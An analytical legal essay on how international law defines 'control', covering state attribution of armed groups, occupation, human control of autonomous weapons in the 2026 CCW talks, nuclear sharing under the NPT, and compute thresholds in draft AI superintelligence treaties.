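The more serious worry is that a state can avoid meeting the test by paying for a war and helping plan it, but leaving the details to local commanders so that it never has to order an atrocity. Judge Al-Khasawneh, dissenting in the 2007 case, warned that the majority's test let states carry out criminal policies through others without direct responsibility. Kalandarishvili-Mueller (2020), in *Transforming a Prima Facie NIAC into an IAC*, favours overall control for classifying conflicts, partly because it makes it harder for states to escape their duties under IHL. ("NIAC" and "IAC" stand for non-international and international armed conflict.) The paper also disputes the premise that IHL has no criteria of its own, and finds a threshold in the Third Geneva Convention's requirement that irregular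 fighters belong to a party to the conflict.

In the example, State A is still responsible for arming the rebels, and it may have breached a duty to prevent the crime. But the victims' families may get little from this, as Bosnia found in 2007. The tests may differ because they serve different purposes, but that doesn't show that the threshold for attribution should be as high as the court set it.

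### Carron's proposal

Djemila Carron rejects both existing tests, effective control and overall control, as ways to decide whether a civil war has become international. Carron's proposal separates two features of control that these tests combine: how strict it is and how much of the armed group's activity it covers. Effective control is strict and specific to an operation, while overall control is looser and covers the group as a whole.

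Carron then distinguishes two situations. If there was no armed conflict before, and a state is said to have started one by attacking another state through an armed group, the state's control over the group must be strict and specific to the attack. If a civil war was already under way, the control must be strict and general. Control must be strict because a party to an international conflict takes on many duties, and a state can't make a group respect them unless it controls the group closely.

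State A would probably fail this test because, although it helps with planning, the rebels have ignored its advice before. The conflict would therefore remain a civil war. The proposal matches duties to capacity better than the overall control test does. But it also gives a sponsor a reason to limit its involvement, and it adds two tests to a field in which soldiers already struggle to know which test applies.

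### What states do in practice

A better test would make little difference if the parties to a conflict ignored it. Hrnjaz and Radončić examined more than 20 conflicts in which foreign states supported an armed group to some degree and scholars had asked whether this made the conflict international. They found none in which all the parties applied the law of international conflict on that basis. They studied four cases in detail.

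From 2014, Russia supported two self-proclaimed republics in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. By one estimate, it came to supply as much as 90 percent of one republic's budget. Russia denied controlling the republics, which mostly played down its influence. Ukraine called them Russian proxies and the territory occupied, but there is no sign that it considered whether captured fighters might qualify as prisoners of war. In 2014 Amnesty International thought Russia's support had made the conflict international, while Human Rights Watch did not.

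Azerbaijan described the authorities in Nagorno-Karabakh, its breakaway Armenian-populated region, as Armenia's puppet. Armenia said it only guaranteed the region's security. In 2015, the European Court of Human Rights found that Armenia and the region were closely integrated, over a strong dissent based on a different reading of the evidence.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo is the most telling case because Rwanda's leader, Paul Kagame, eventually admitted backing the rebels who overthrew President Mobutu in 1997. His admission did not change the law that the parties applied. In a later war, the Congolese government called two rebel movements proxies of Rwanda and Uganda. It then granted their members an amnesty that lawful combatants would not have needed, covering acts such as bearing arms against their own nation.

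In Yemen, Iran gave the Houthis weapons and training, but they disregarded its advice about their operation in Sanaa, the capital. Iran therefore did not meet the second part of the overall control test, and most analysts classified the conflict as non-international. Yemen nevertheless attributed the Houthis' actions to Iran, while putting Houthi members on trial for attacks on military targets.

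The parties behaved in much the same way whether or not the evidence showed control. Hrnjaz and Radončić attribute this to political interests rather than disagreement about the right test. A sponsor that admits control also admits unlawful intervention, and the rebels lose their claim to be an independent movement. The government fighting them would then have to consider giving them immunity.

This explanation is persuasive, though the evidence is weaker than the phrase "never applied" suggests. Yemen is a useful comparison, but if Iran lacked control, the parties had no duty on that ground to apply the law of international conflict. Some lawyers also think that a state may deny prisoner-of-war status to its own nationals, so a trial of rebels does not conclusively prove a violation. The cases do establish that warring parties are unlikely to answer honestly when they apply a functional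 test themselves. Hrnjaz and Radončić suggest stronger powers for neutral fact-finders, and special agreements in which the parties accept extra rules without conceding what kind of conflict they are in.

### When territory is occupied

An army that controls foreign territory has duties to the people living there, including maintaining public order and, as far as its means allow, ensuring food and medical supplies. These duties begin when the territory is occupied, which Article 42 of the 1907 Hague Regulations defines as being "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". The occupation covers only the areas where that authority "has been established and can be exercised".

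The article uses the word "authority", but courts and commentators usually say "effective control". Unlike in *Nicaragua*, the phrase here concerns who is able to govern, and an occupier doesn't have to direct any particular operation.

Tristan Ferraro, a legal adviser at the ICRC, proposed three conditions in a 2012 article, all of which must be met:

1. Foreign forces are physically present without the consent of the local government that was in power when they invaded.
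2. Their presence has made that government substantially or completely unable to exercise its powers, or could do so.
3. The foreign forces are in a position to exercise authority in its place.

The second and third conditions cover powers that the foreign army has not used. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg likewise held in 1948 that Germany still occupied areas of Greece and Yugoslavia that partisans had temporarily taken, because German forces could have retaken them whenever they wished.

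The International Court of Justice applied a stricter test in 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. It asked whether Ugandan forces had actually substituted their own authority for that of the Congolese government, and found that they had in the district of Ituri, where a Ugandan commander had created a new province and appointed its governor. Judge Kooijmans thought this approach too narrow, because an army that seized a region might avoid an occupier's duties to the people there by declining to govern it.

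### Whether an occupation can outlast the troops

Ferraro's first condition requires troops on the ground. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in *Sargsyan v. Azerbaijan* (2015) that naval or air control through a blockade is not enough. Gaza is a hard case for this rule, because Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers in 2005 but kept control of the airspace, the coast and most of the crossings. Requiring troops would mean that Israel's duties as an occupier ended with the withdrawal, but dropping the requirement might have left Israel obliged to police streets that its forces no longer patrolled.

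Under the ICRC's "functional approach", when an occupier withdraws but keeps important governmental powers, the law of occupation continues to apply to those powers. A state that controls what enters a territory must let in food and medicine, for example, but it need not run the schools if it has no power over them.

The International Court of Justice took a similar view in its July 2024 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territory. It held that a continuous military presence was not decisive, and that Israel's duties in Gaza had remained "commensurate with the degree of its effective control". The court referred to Israel's control of the borders, restrictions on the movement of people and goods, collection of import and export taxes, and military control of a buffer zone.

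This approach stops a state from keeping its powers while shedding the duties that go with them. It also makes the law less certain, because the court did not list which duties went with which powers, and an aid agency at a closed crossing may need to know. The court's reasoning concerns a state that had previously established its authority over the territory, so it doesn't make every blockade or air campaign an occupation.

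### Occupation by proxy

A state may also hold territory through forces that are not its own. Suppose the rebels in the earlier example drive state B's officials out of a province and govern it themselves. For state A to be the occupier, it must control the rebels, and the rebels must control the province.

The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted this type of occupation in *Blaškić* (2000), where trial judges held that Croatia occupied parts of Bosnia through its overall control of a Bosnian Croat force. In *Naletilić and Martinović* (2003), other trial judges held that overall control tests whether a conflict is international, and that occupation requires a further degree of control. The two holdings are compatible if overall control describes the state's link to the group and the stricter standard describes the group's hold on the land, but the judgments do not state this distinction so clearly.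 In the 2005 case, the International Court of Justice declined to treat Uganda as the occupier of areas held by Congolese rebels, because Uganda did not control the rebels.

The overall control test is harder to defend for proxy occupation than for classifying conflicts. An occupier must keep order and maintain hospitals, among other duties, and a state that merely helps plan a group's campaigns may be unable to make the group do either. Carron's argument for close control is strongest here. But if the test is too strict, the people in the province may have no occupier to hold to account, even though a foreign state made the takeover possible.

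### Naming the question

Courts now use "effective control" to mean direction of a specific operation when they attribute conduct to a state, and the ability to govern when they decide whether territory is occupied. In criminal trials of commanders, as Rikhof and Cocan explain, it means the material ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes. In *Loizidou*, the European Court of Human Rights used "effective overall control" to describe the Turkish army's control of northern Cyprus, before the Yugoslavia tribunal had given "overall control" a separate meaning. The word "control" serves still other purposes in demands for human control of weapons and in arms treaties that refer to places under a state's "jurisdiction or control".

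A drafter who writes "effective control" and relies on case law to define it will import all of this. It is safer to state in the definition what the test is used to decide. A treaty could provide that, *for the purpose of deciding whether a group's conduct is the conduct of a state*, control means direction of the operation in which the conduct occurred. A separate article could provide that, *for the purpose of deciding whether this treaty applies to a conflict*, control means material support together with a part in military planning. If the drafter wants one standard for both, as the judges in *Tadić* did, the text should state that too. It should also name a body other than the parties to decide whether control exists, because Ukraine, Russia and the Donbas republics would each have had reasons to misapply even a clear definition.

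## Human control over autonomous weapons

Humanitarian law also has difficulty with a person's control over a weapon, as distinct from a state's control over people or land. No humanitarian law treaty states a duty of "human control". Diplomats have spent more than a decade trying to write such a duty for autonomous weapons, and they still disagree about whether it would be new or would describe existing duties.

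After a person activates an autonomous weapon, it uses its sensors and a stored description of its targets to choose what to attack. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot makes every targeting decision from the ground isn't autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

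The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft called the rolling text as the talks went on. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

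### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

Campaigners want "meaningful human control over the use of force", as Human Rights Watch (2025) told the expert group. "Meaningful" excludes nominal control, such as that of an operator who approves every strike a computer suggests. But the word does not specify how much control is enough, so two governments could both accept the phrase and still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it.

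US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). A counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target) used in a city. This wording fits many more weapons than "meaningful human control" does, but it sets no minimum level of judgment. The requirement also concerns a weapon's design, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will exercise judgment when using the weapon.

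According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected in 2019 to any mention of human control in the expert group's guiding principles and accepted only "consideration of the human element".

The rolling text combined them in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, the phrase is not part of any ban. It names something "needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

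Campaigners thus gained a requirement of control but lost the word "meaningful". "Context-appropriate" serves much the same purpose as the American "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that in 2025 the chair asked states whether the term meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target.

In March 2026 the US delegation still refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Pakistan's delegate argued in the final week that this wording would replace capacity, an ability to act, with care, a standard of conduct. A commander who acted diligently would then have met the duty of care "whatever the system was capable of doing".

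The chair's solution was to change the word order to "control and human judgement", so that "human" describes only "judgement" and the phrase "human control" disappears. Israel welcomed the change because the older order implied continuous supervision of the weapon. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Pakistan objected that the new order might suggest a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked the group to apply "human" to both words.

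The chair used the new order when presenting the adopted report, so the reversal remained. Greece and Colombia had accepted it because the draft's next sentence made clear that human beings exercise the control. Given that sentence, the reversal took a slogan from campaigners but changed little of substance. Compared with 2019, they gained a separate requirement of control and human judgement in a consensus text.

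### Which weapons the text covers

The December text characterises an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand.

If a definition joins the three tasks with "and", so that a weapon must perform all of them alone to count as autonomous, a government might put a person in nominal charge of one task and claim that the weapon isn't autonomous. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the law professor Aurel Sari proposes dropping "identify" from the definition, as the May 2025 draft briefly did. Sari points out that people and machines share the work of identifying targets even when a weapon is highly autonomous. People choose the category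 of target and build the profile before launch, and the weapon then matches what it senses against that profile. The proposal is sensible because a definition with fewer tasks gives governments fewer ways to avoid it.

Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair explained for the record how to read the final characterisation, in paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and the group had declined to adopt proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A ship's gun that can find and fire at targets by itself would therefore count even if its crew normally aims it by hand. The American rules on foreign investment similarly count a power "whether or not exercised".

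The chair also explained that a human choice of targets is specific enough to take a weapon outside the characterisation if the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation, as in an order to destroy "that column of tanks". A class of targets, such as "tanks", is not specific enough if the weapon decides which members of the class to attack.

### When use is forbidden, and what control involves

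The most important ban in the December text is on using an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Both abilities are necessary. A commander who knows that a weapon will drift into a town, but can't stop it, has anticipated its effects without limiting them.

The text then lists measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. They include:

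- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- a safeguard against the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission;
- a means of deactivating the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
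- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects.

States disagreed about how binding this list should be. The ICRC told the group that every measure was a minimum, although the details would vary from case to case. Israel called the measures practical tools and wanted to add "where appropriate", and Canada denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. Norway praised a version of the introductory wording that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That version leaves unclear whether an attack is unlawful if the commander has skipped one of the measures.

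### Intervention and foresight are different tests

A weapon is characterised as autonomous if it identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator intervening. The duty to maintain human control depends on whether people can foresee and limit the weapon's effects. A weapon can therefore lack human control in the first sense but be under considerable control in the second, such as a radar-seeking munition used over an empty desert.

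More worryingly, the characterisation may exclude systems over which people have little control. According to the Lieber Institute, Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets during the war in Gaza, and operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. Because a person approved each target, a system used in this way would fall outside the characterisation. The general rules of humanitarian law would still apply, but the measures on human judgement and control would not. Yet an operator with 20 seconds per target may foresee much less about the result than the officer who launches a munition over the desert.

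Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign coalition, urges states to keep the characterisation broad, because states owe the special duties only for weapons it covers. A broad characterisation alone doesn't cover the hurried operator, because the test is still whether a human intervenes. To cover that operator, a drafter needs a separate rule for systems that recommend targets, with a minimum standard for human review of the recommendations.

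### A munition with a target type, an area and a time limit

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that Sari uses as an example, attacks radars. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It circles over a designated area, compares the signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives at any radar that matches. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

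Suppose a commander sends one such munition over ten kilometres square of desert for two hours, to attack air-defence radars only. The December text applies as follows:

1. The weapon is autonomous. The commander has chosen a target type, an area and a time limit, but the munition chooses the particular radar. If the commander had instead picked out one known group of radars, the weapon would fall outside the characterisation on the chair's reading.
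2. The ban doesn't apply if the commander knows that no civilian equipment in the area gives off a similar signal and that nobody lives near the likely targets.
3. The measures are in place if an officer has assessed the attack's legality, the munition cannot add new signals to its library or leave the area, and it disables itself after two hours. It can make only one attack, because it destroys itself in the process.

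The attack can therefore satisfy the text although nobody approves the strike itself.

The duration of an attack is itself a measure of control, because the commander's information at launch goes out of date while the weapon is in flight. As an example with invented figures, if the target area contains five radars and in any hour there is a 1 percent chance of civilians stopping beside a given radar, the chance that civilians stop beside at least one radar is about 10 percent over two hours (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 70 percent over 24 hours (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). The weapon and the quality of the commander's information at launch are the same in both cases.

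### Whether a decision before launch is enough

If a family shelters beside one of the radars an hour after launch, the munition will still dive at the radar because it detects only radar signals.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. The commander can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but only the weapon can check, after launch, that the object on the sensor is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

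In a position paper that Sari criticises, the ICRC instead treats the attack as beginning at activation, when the user must be satisfied that every possible strike, over the whole area and period of operation, will be lawful. Sari objects that there is no particular target to verify at activation. If humans had to make every legal determination beforehand, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept.

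Sari sees three ways to deal with duties that arise after launch. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the legal assessment itself, but current systems can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or their property might be harmed, which makes it considerably less useful.

Sari is right that verification continues after launch. The ICRC's tight limits on area and time are still a good remedy in the case of the family in the desert, because they leave less for the munition to verify.

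Negotiators had the same argument in the last week of the talks. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway's delegate warned that the draft might treat a determination made before a weapon's activation as sufficient in every case. Norway wanted people to remain able to put their judgements into effect, including when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate feared that the determination would replace control altogether, since a state could predict in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully and then have no means of constraining it.

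Singapore replied that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system when missiles arrive within seconds. Israel rejected the idea that humanitarian law requires a human determination for each use. Norway answered that its wording required people to be able to apply the result of a judgement to the weapon at the point when the law calls for that judgement, but did not require constant supervision.

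Singapore's objection is strong for air defence but weak for a munition that circles for two hours. A treaty could therefore require a means of recall whenever a person would have time to use it between launch and attack.

### What the adopted report kept and lost

The final report contains a characterisation, a requirement of control and human judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It is weaker than the earlier drafts because the group removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes.

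The last of these cuts weakens the ban on unforeseeable effects the most. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had treated predictability and the related requirements as part of putting that ban into practice. A commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. The ban may still imply predictability, but a state that doubts that another state's weapon is predictable no longer has agreed wording to cite in a challenge.

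A smaller change weakened the duty to understand the weapon. The December text would have had states use testing and training to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript for 3 September, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the revised text would ensure only that these "can be understood". A weapon with a clear manual could meet the new wording even if its crew had never read it.

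In the same redraft, the chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and "should" might have weakened states' existing duties.

The paragraph numbers changed along with the text. In the July draft, paragraph 36 contained the control requirement and its measures. On 3 September the measures were in paragraph 37. By the time Turkey made its statement, hours before adoption, the rule on mission parameters was in paragraph 36(d) and legal reviews of weapons had moved to paragraph 37. Commentary from August therefore can't be used as a guide to the adopted version, which the UN's disarmament office lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

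### A new standard or the old law

Turkey's delegate stated for the record that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control. Turkey understood "must" in the draft to mean only duties that each state already had. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so its existing duties do not include Article 57 as a treaty rule.

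The ICRC also derives control from existing law. It told the experts that humans must control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The listed measures are ways to control those effects. Turkey takes the absence of a new standard to mean that the text adds no duties, whereas the ICRC takes it to mean that existing law already requires most of what the text contains.

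Turkey's position on the report's legal force is well founded, since an expert report is not a treaty. But Turkey's statement doesn't settle how much existing law requires, and a court could adopt the ICRC's view of that law without treating the report as binding.

The United States likewise argues that humanitarian law already requires human judgment where it matters. It adds that fixed standards would hold back its forces against adversaries who ignore them, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that human control is an important element of compliance, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. Letting each state decide what counts as control would leave the term without a shared meaning.

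Other governments and campaigners want new law. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC also seeks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

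The ICRC would limit the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These stay military, whereas a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon. The ICRC presents these two rules as additions to existing law, and neither was in the July draft.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

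A majority supported binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The experts have two years, until 2028, to develop it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

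Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. The new mandate is somewhat better, because it requires work on an instrument. But the convention still works by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol in 2028 even if the experts recommend one.

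## What a state answers for in arms treaties and draft AI treaties

A treaty binds states, but companies, private owners or foreign armies often hold the things it regulates. Its drafters therefore have to choose what makes a state responsible for a weapon, a factory or a computer. Two arms treaties rely on territory, jurisdiction, ownership and control, and draft AI treaties borrow from both.

### Control over nuclear weapons

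The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article I forbids these states to transfer nuclear weapons or "control over such weapons" to anyone, directly or indirectly, and Article II forbids every other party to receive either. The treaty does not define control, but if it banned only the transfer of weapons, a nuclear power could keep title to a bomb and still give another government the power to fire it. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* contains the full text.

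"Control" serves a different purpose in Article III, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their nuclear material. The duty covers peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". A government therefore can't avoid inspection by building a reactor it controls in another country.

### The dispute over NATO's nuclear sharing

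The first American warheads reached Europe in September 1954, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* lists five countries that now host American nuclear weapons: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American forces keep custody of the weapons in peacetime. Some allies train crews and supply aircraft that can carry the weapons. If war breaks out, the US President can release them to allied governments under the Atomic Energy Act, as Ivanova (2023) explains.

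NATO (2024) maintains that nuclear sharing respects the treaty because the United States keeps "full custody and control". It adds that the arrangements predate the treaty, that the negotiators took them into account, and that Russia accepted them until 2015. Pacific Forum (2025) cites a Russian statement at the treaty's review conference in April 2015 and a Chinese article from November 2024 arguing that nuclear sharing challenges the treaty's authority.

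In peacetime, the American position is good even on a functional test. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear sharing* describes coded locks that prevent a host country from detonating the weapons on its own at short notice. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were only contractual, and the company had nothing like these locks to enforce them.

The position is much weaker in wartime, because it is hard to argue that the United States has transferred nothing once an allied pilot takes off with a released bomb. According to the same article, the United States answers that the treaty would "no longer be controlling" in a nuclear war. This defence depends on the treaty ceasing to apply at about the time the transfer would breach it.

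Critics can also point to the second half of Article I, which forbids nuclear powers to assist other states in acquiring control over nuclear weapons. Training a foreign crew to drop a bomb that it may one day receive looks like such assistance. However, the other parties joined the treaty, whose negotiators knew about the nuclear-sharing arrangements, according to NATO. That history probably makes nuclear sharing permissible under the treaty, but it would not settle how to read the same words in a new one.

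A drafter can avoid the problem by stating when control passes and whether a planned handover counts. The question would arise for military AI if a state stored encrypted model weights on an ally's servers and promised to supply the key in a crisis. The ally would possess the weights but could not run the model without the key, and both governments would have prepared for the key to be handed over.

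### Places under a state's jurisdiction or control

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, refers to control over places, not over weapons. Article I, in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, requires a state to destroy any chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses", or that are in "any place under its jurisdiction or control". A state whose army holds a foreign province would therefore presumably have to destroy the shells in a depot there, even if it did not own them and had no right to be in the province. Article II has twelve numbered definitions, but none of "jurisdiction" or "control".

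A formula this broad will often cover two states at once. Suppose state A keeps chemical shells at its military base in state B. The convention gives each of them different duties:

- State A must declare the shells, with their location and quantity, and destroy them.
- State B must report that there are foreign weapons on its territory, and make "the fullest efforts" to have them removed within a year of the convention taking effect for it.

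State B doesn't have to supply the detailed inventory, which it might be unable to compile if state A's guards kept its officials out. This exemption applies only if another state owns and possesses the shells and has jurisdiction or control over the place where they are. If state A had merely left them in a warehouse under state B's jurisdiction, state B would have to declare them in full. This is a sensible way to handle overlapping responsibility, because each state's duty matches what it can do.

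The convention applies to private firms through the states that regulate them. According to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, Article VI requires each state to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A state must also extend its criminal law to its nationals' acts anywhere, but a brief from the Hong Kong Legislative Council quotes this duty as covering "natural persons". If a company makes a nerve agent abroad, its home state must therefore be able to prosecute managers who are its citizens, but the clause does not require it to prosecute the company.

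### What the 2025 draft agreement covers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction, have written a full draft agreement to stop anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would initially make up its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same limits on training but gave the work to an international agency with a 15-member council. No government has adopted either version.

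The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft relies on numerical limits. Any unauthorised AI development that exceeds them "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, and the draft provides no way to rebut the assumption. The researchers would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

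A "training run" is any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which include its weights. The definition covers the initial training, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It leaves out methods that don't change the parameters, such as writing better prompts. The draft measures a run in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that the chips perform, and sets three limits:

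- Above 10²² operations, a state must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing.
- Above 10²³ operations, the draft bans further training of an existing model. All training of a model that is older than the agreement counts as further training.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, it bans any training run, although the Technical Body may make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars.

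A "covered chip cluster" is a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 has a total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US chip rules, of 15,840, so the threshold is 253,440 TPP. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if fast enough connections link them, or if they work on a job together. Two servers with eight H100s each in one building are exactly at the threshold, so they are not covered, but if a third server were added, all three would be.

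The researchers chose the size of the cluster to fit the limits on training. They calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes the main ban hard to break on undeclared chips. At the same speed, though, somebody with an old, powerful model could pass the 10²³ limit on further training in about 73 days, using a cluster that nobody has to declare.

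The draft does not define a covered model, because its limits apply to training runs. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, including DeepSeek-R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴. Under the draft, people could keep running these models on permitted hardware and train them further up to the limit.

### Chips and weights abroad, or in private hands

Under Article IV, a state must not conduct a forbidden run itself, wherever the chips are, or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. Under Article V, it must ensure that all covered clusters within its jurisdiction are in declared facilities, open to monitoring. None of the draft's twenty definitions covers "jurisdiction".

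The state where chips are located is responsible for them. It must register the covered clusters within its jurisdiction and update the register at least every 90 days. If it leaves the agreement, it must remove or disable the clusters on "its territory", so this duty doesn't extend to chips its companies own elsewhere.

Private companies may keep their chips, but some owners of smaller clusters would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. They would keep title and access but lose possession. However, Article I allows only "Parties", which are states, to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The commentary on Article V expressly permits private ownership, but a court might give the commentary little weight, so a final text should include that permission in the article itself.

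Nobody has a corresponding duty for weights. The Technical Body can demand copies of a model from a monitored training run, but no article requires a state to register weights or to get permission before a company sends them abroad. The general duty in Article I, not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI", might cover an especially dangerous transfer, but it would be a vague basis for stopping one.

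### The 2023 draft treaty

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), regulates the models themselves. It would have each state prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ would be legal but regulated. The 2025 draft uses the same upper threshold, but Miotti's ban is far broader. For example, a state would have to forbid anyone from keeping a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1.

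The definitions are looser. "Advanced hardware" means chips that can be used to build systems above the lower threshold, and states must report "large concentrations" of it, but the treaty sets no minimum size. The treaty defines operations as 32-bit, although developers commonly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, it might not count those operations. The 2025 draft avoids this by counting the total in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

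The ban in Article II is not limited by place or jurisdiction. The treaty refers to developers acting "under said State Party's jurisdiction" only in Article XI, which covers additional national rules.

### A firm from X, a cluster in Y and a customer in Z

Suppose a company incorporated in state X operates a cluster equivalent to 5,000 H100s in state Y. A customer in state Z rents the cluster over a network and starts a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take about five days. The newer draft would ban it, and so would the older one if 8-bit operations count under it.

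If all three states have joined the 2025 agreement, state Y must declare the cluster and stop the company from conducting the run there. State X may also have to stop the company, because Article IV limits which entities a state must restrain but not where they operate. That depends on whether a company is still "within its jurisdiction" when it acts abroad, which the draft does not settle. State Z's position depends on who "conducts" a training run. The draft also leaves open whether that is the company that operates the machines or the customer whose code they execute.

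If state Y stays outside the agreement, no state has to declare the cluster. If the company also works through a subsidiary incorporated in state Y, and the operator conducts the run, the training limits may not bind anyone either. Companies can escape the US Entity List in much the same way, by registering a new subsidiary.

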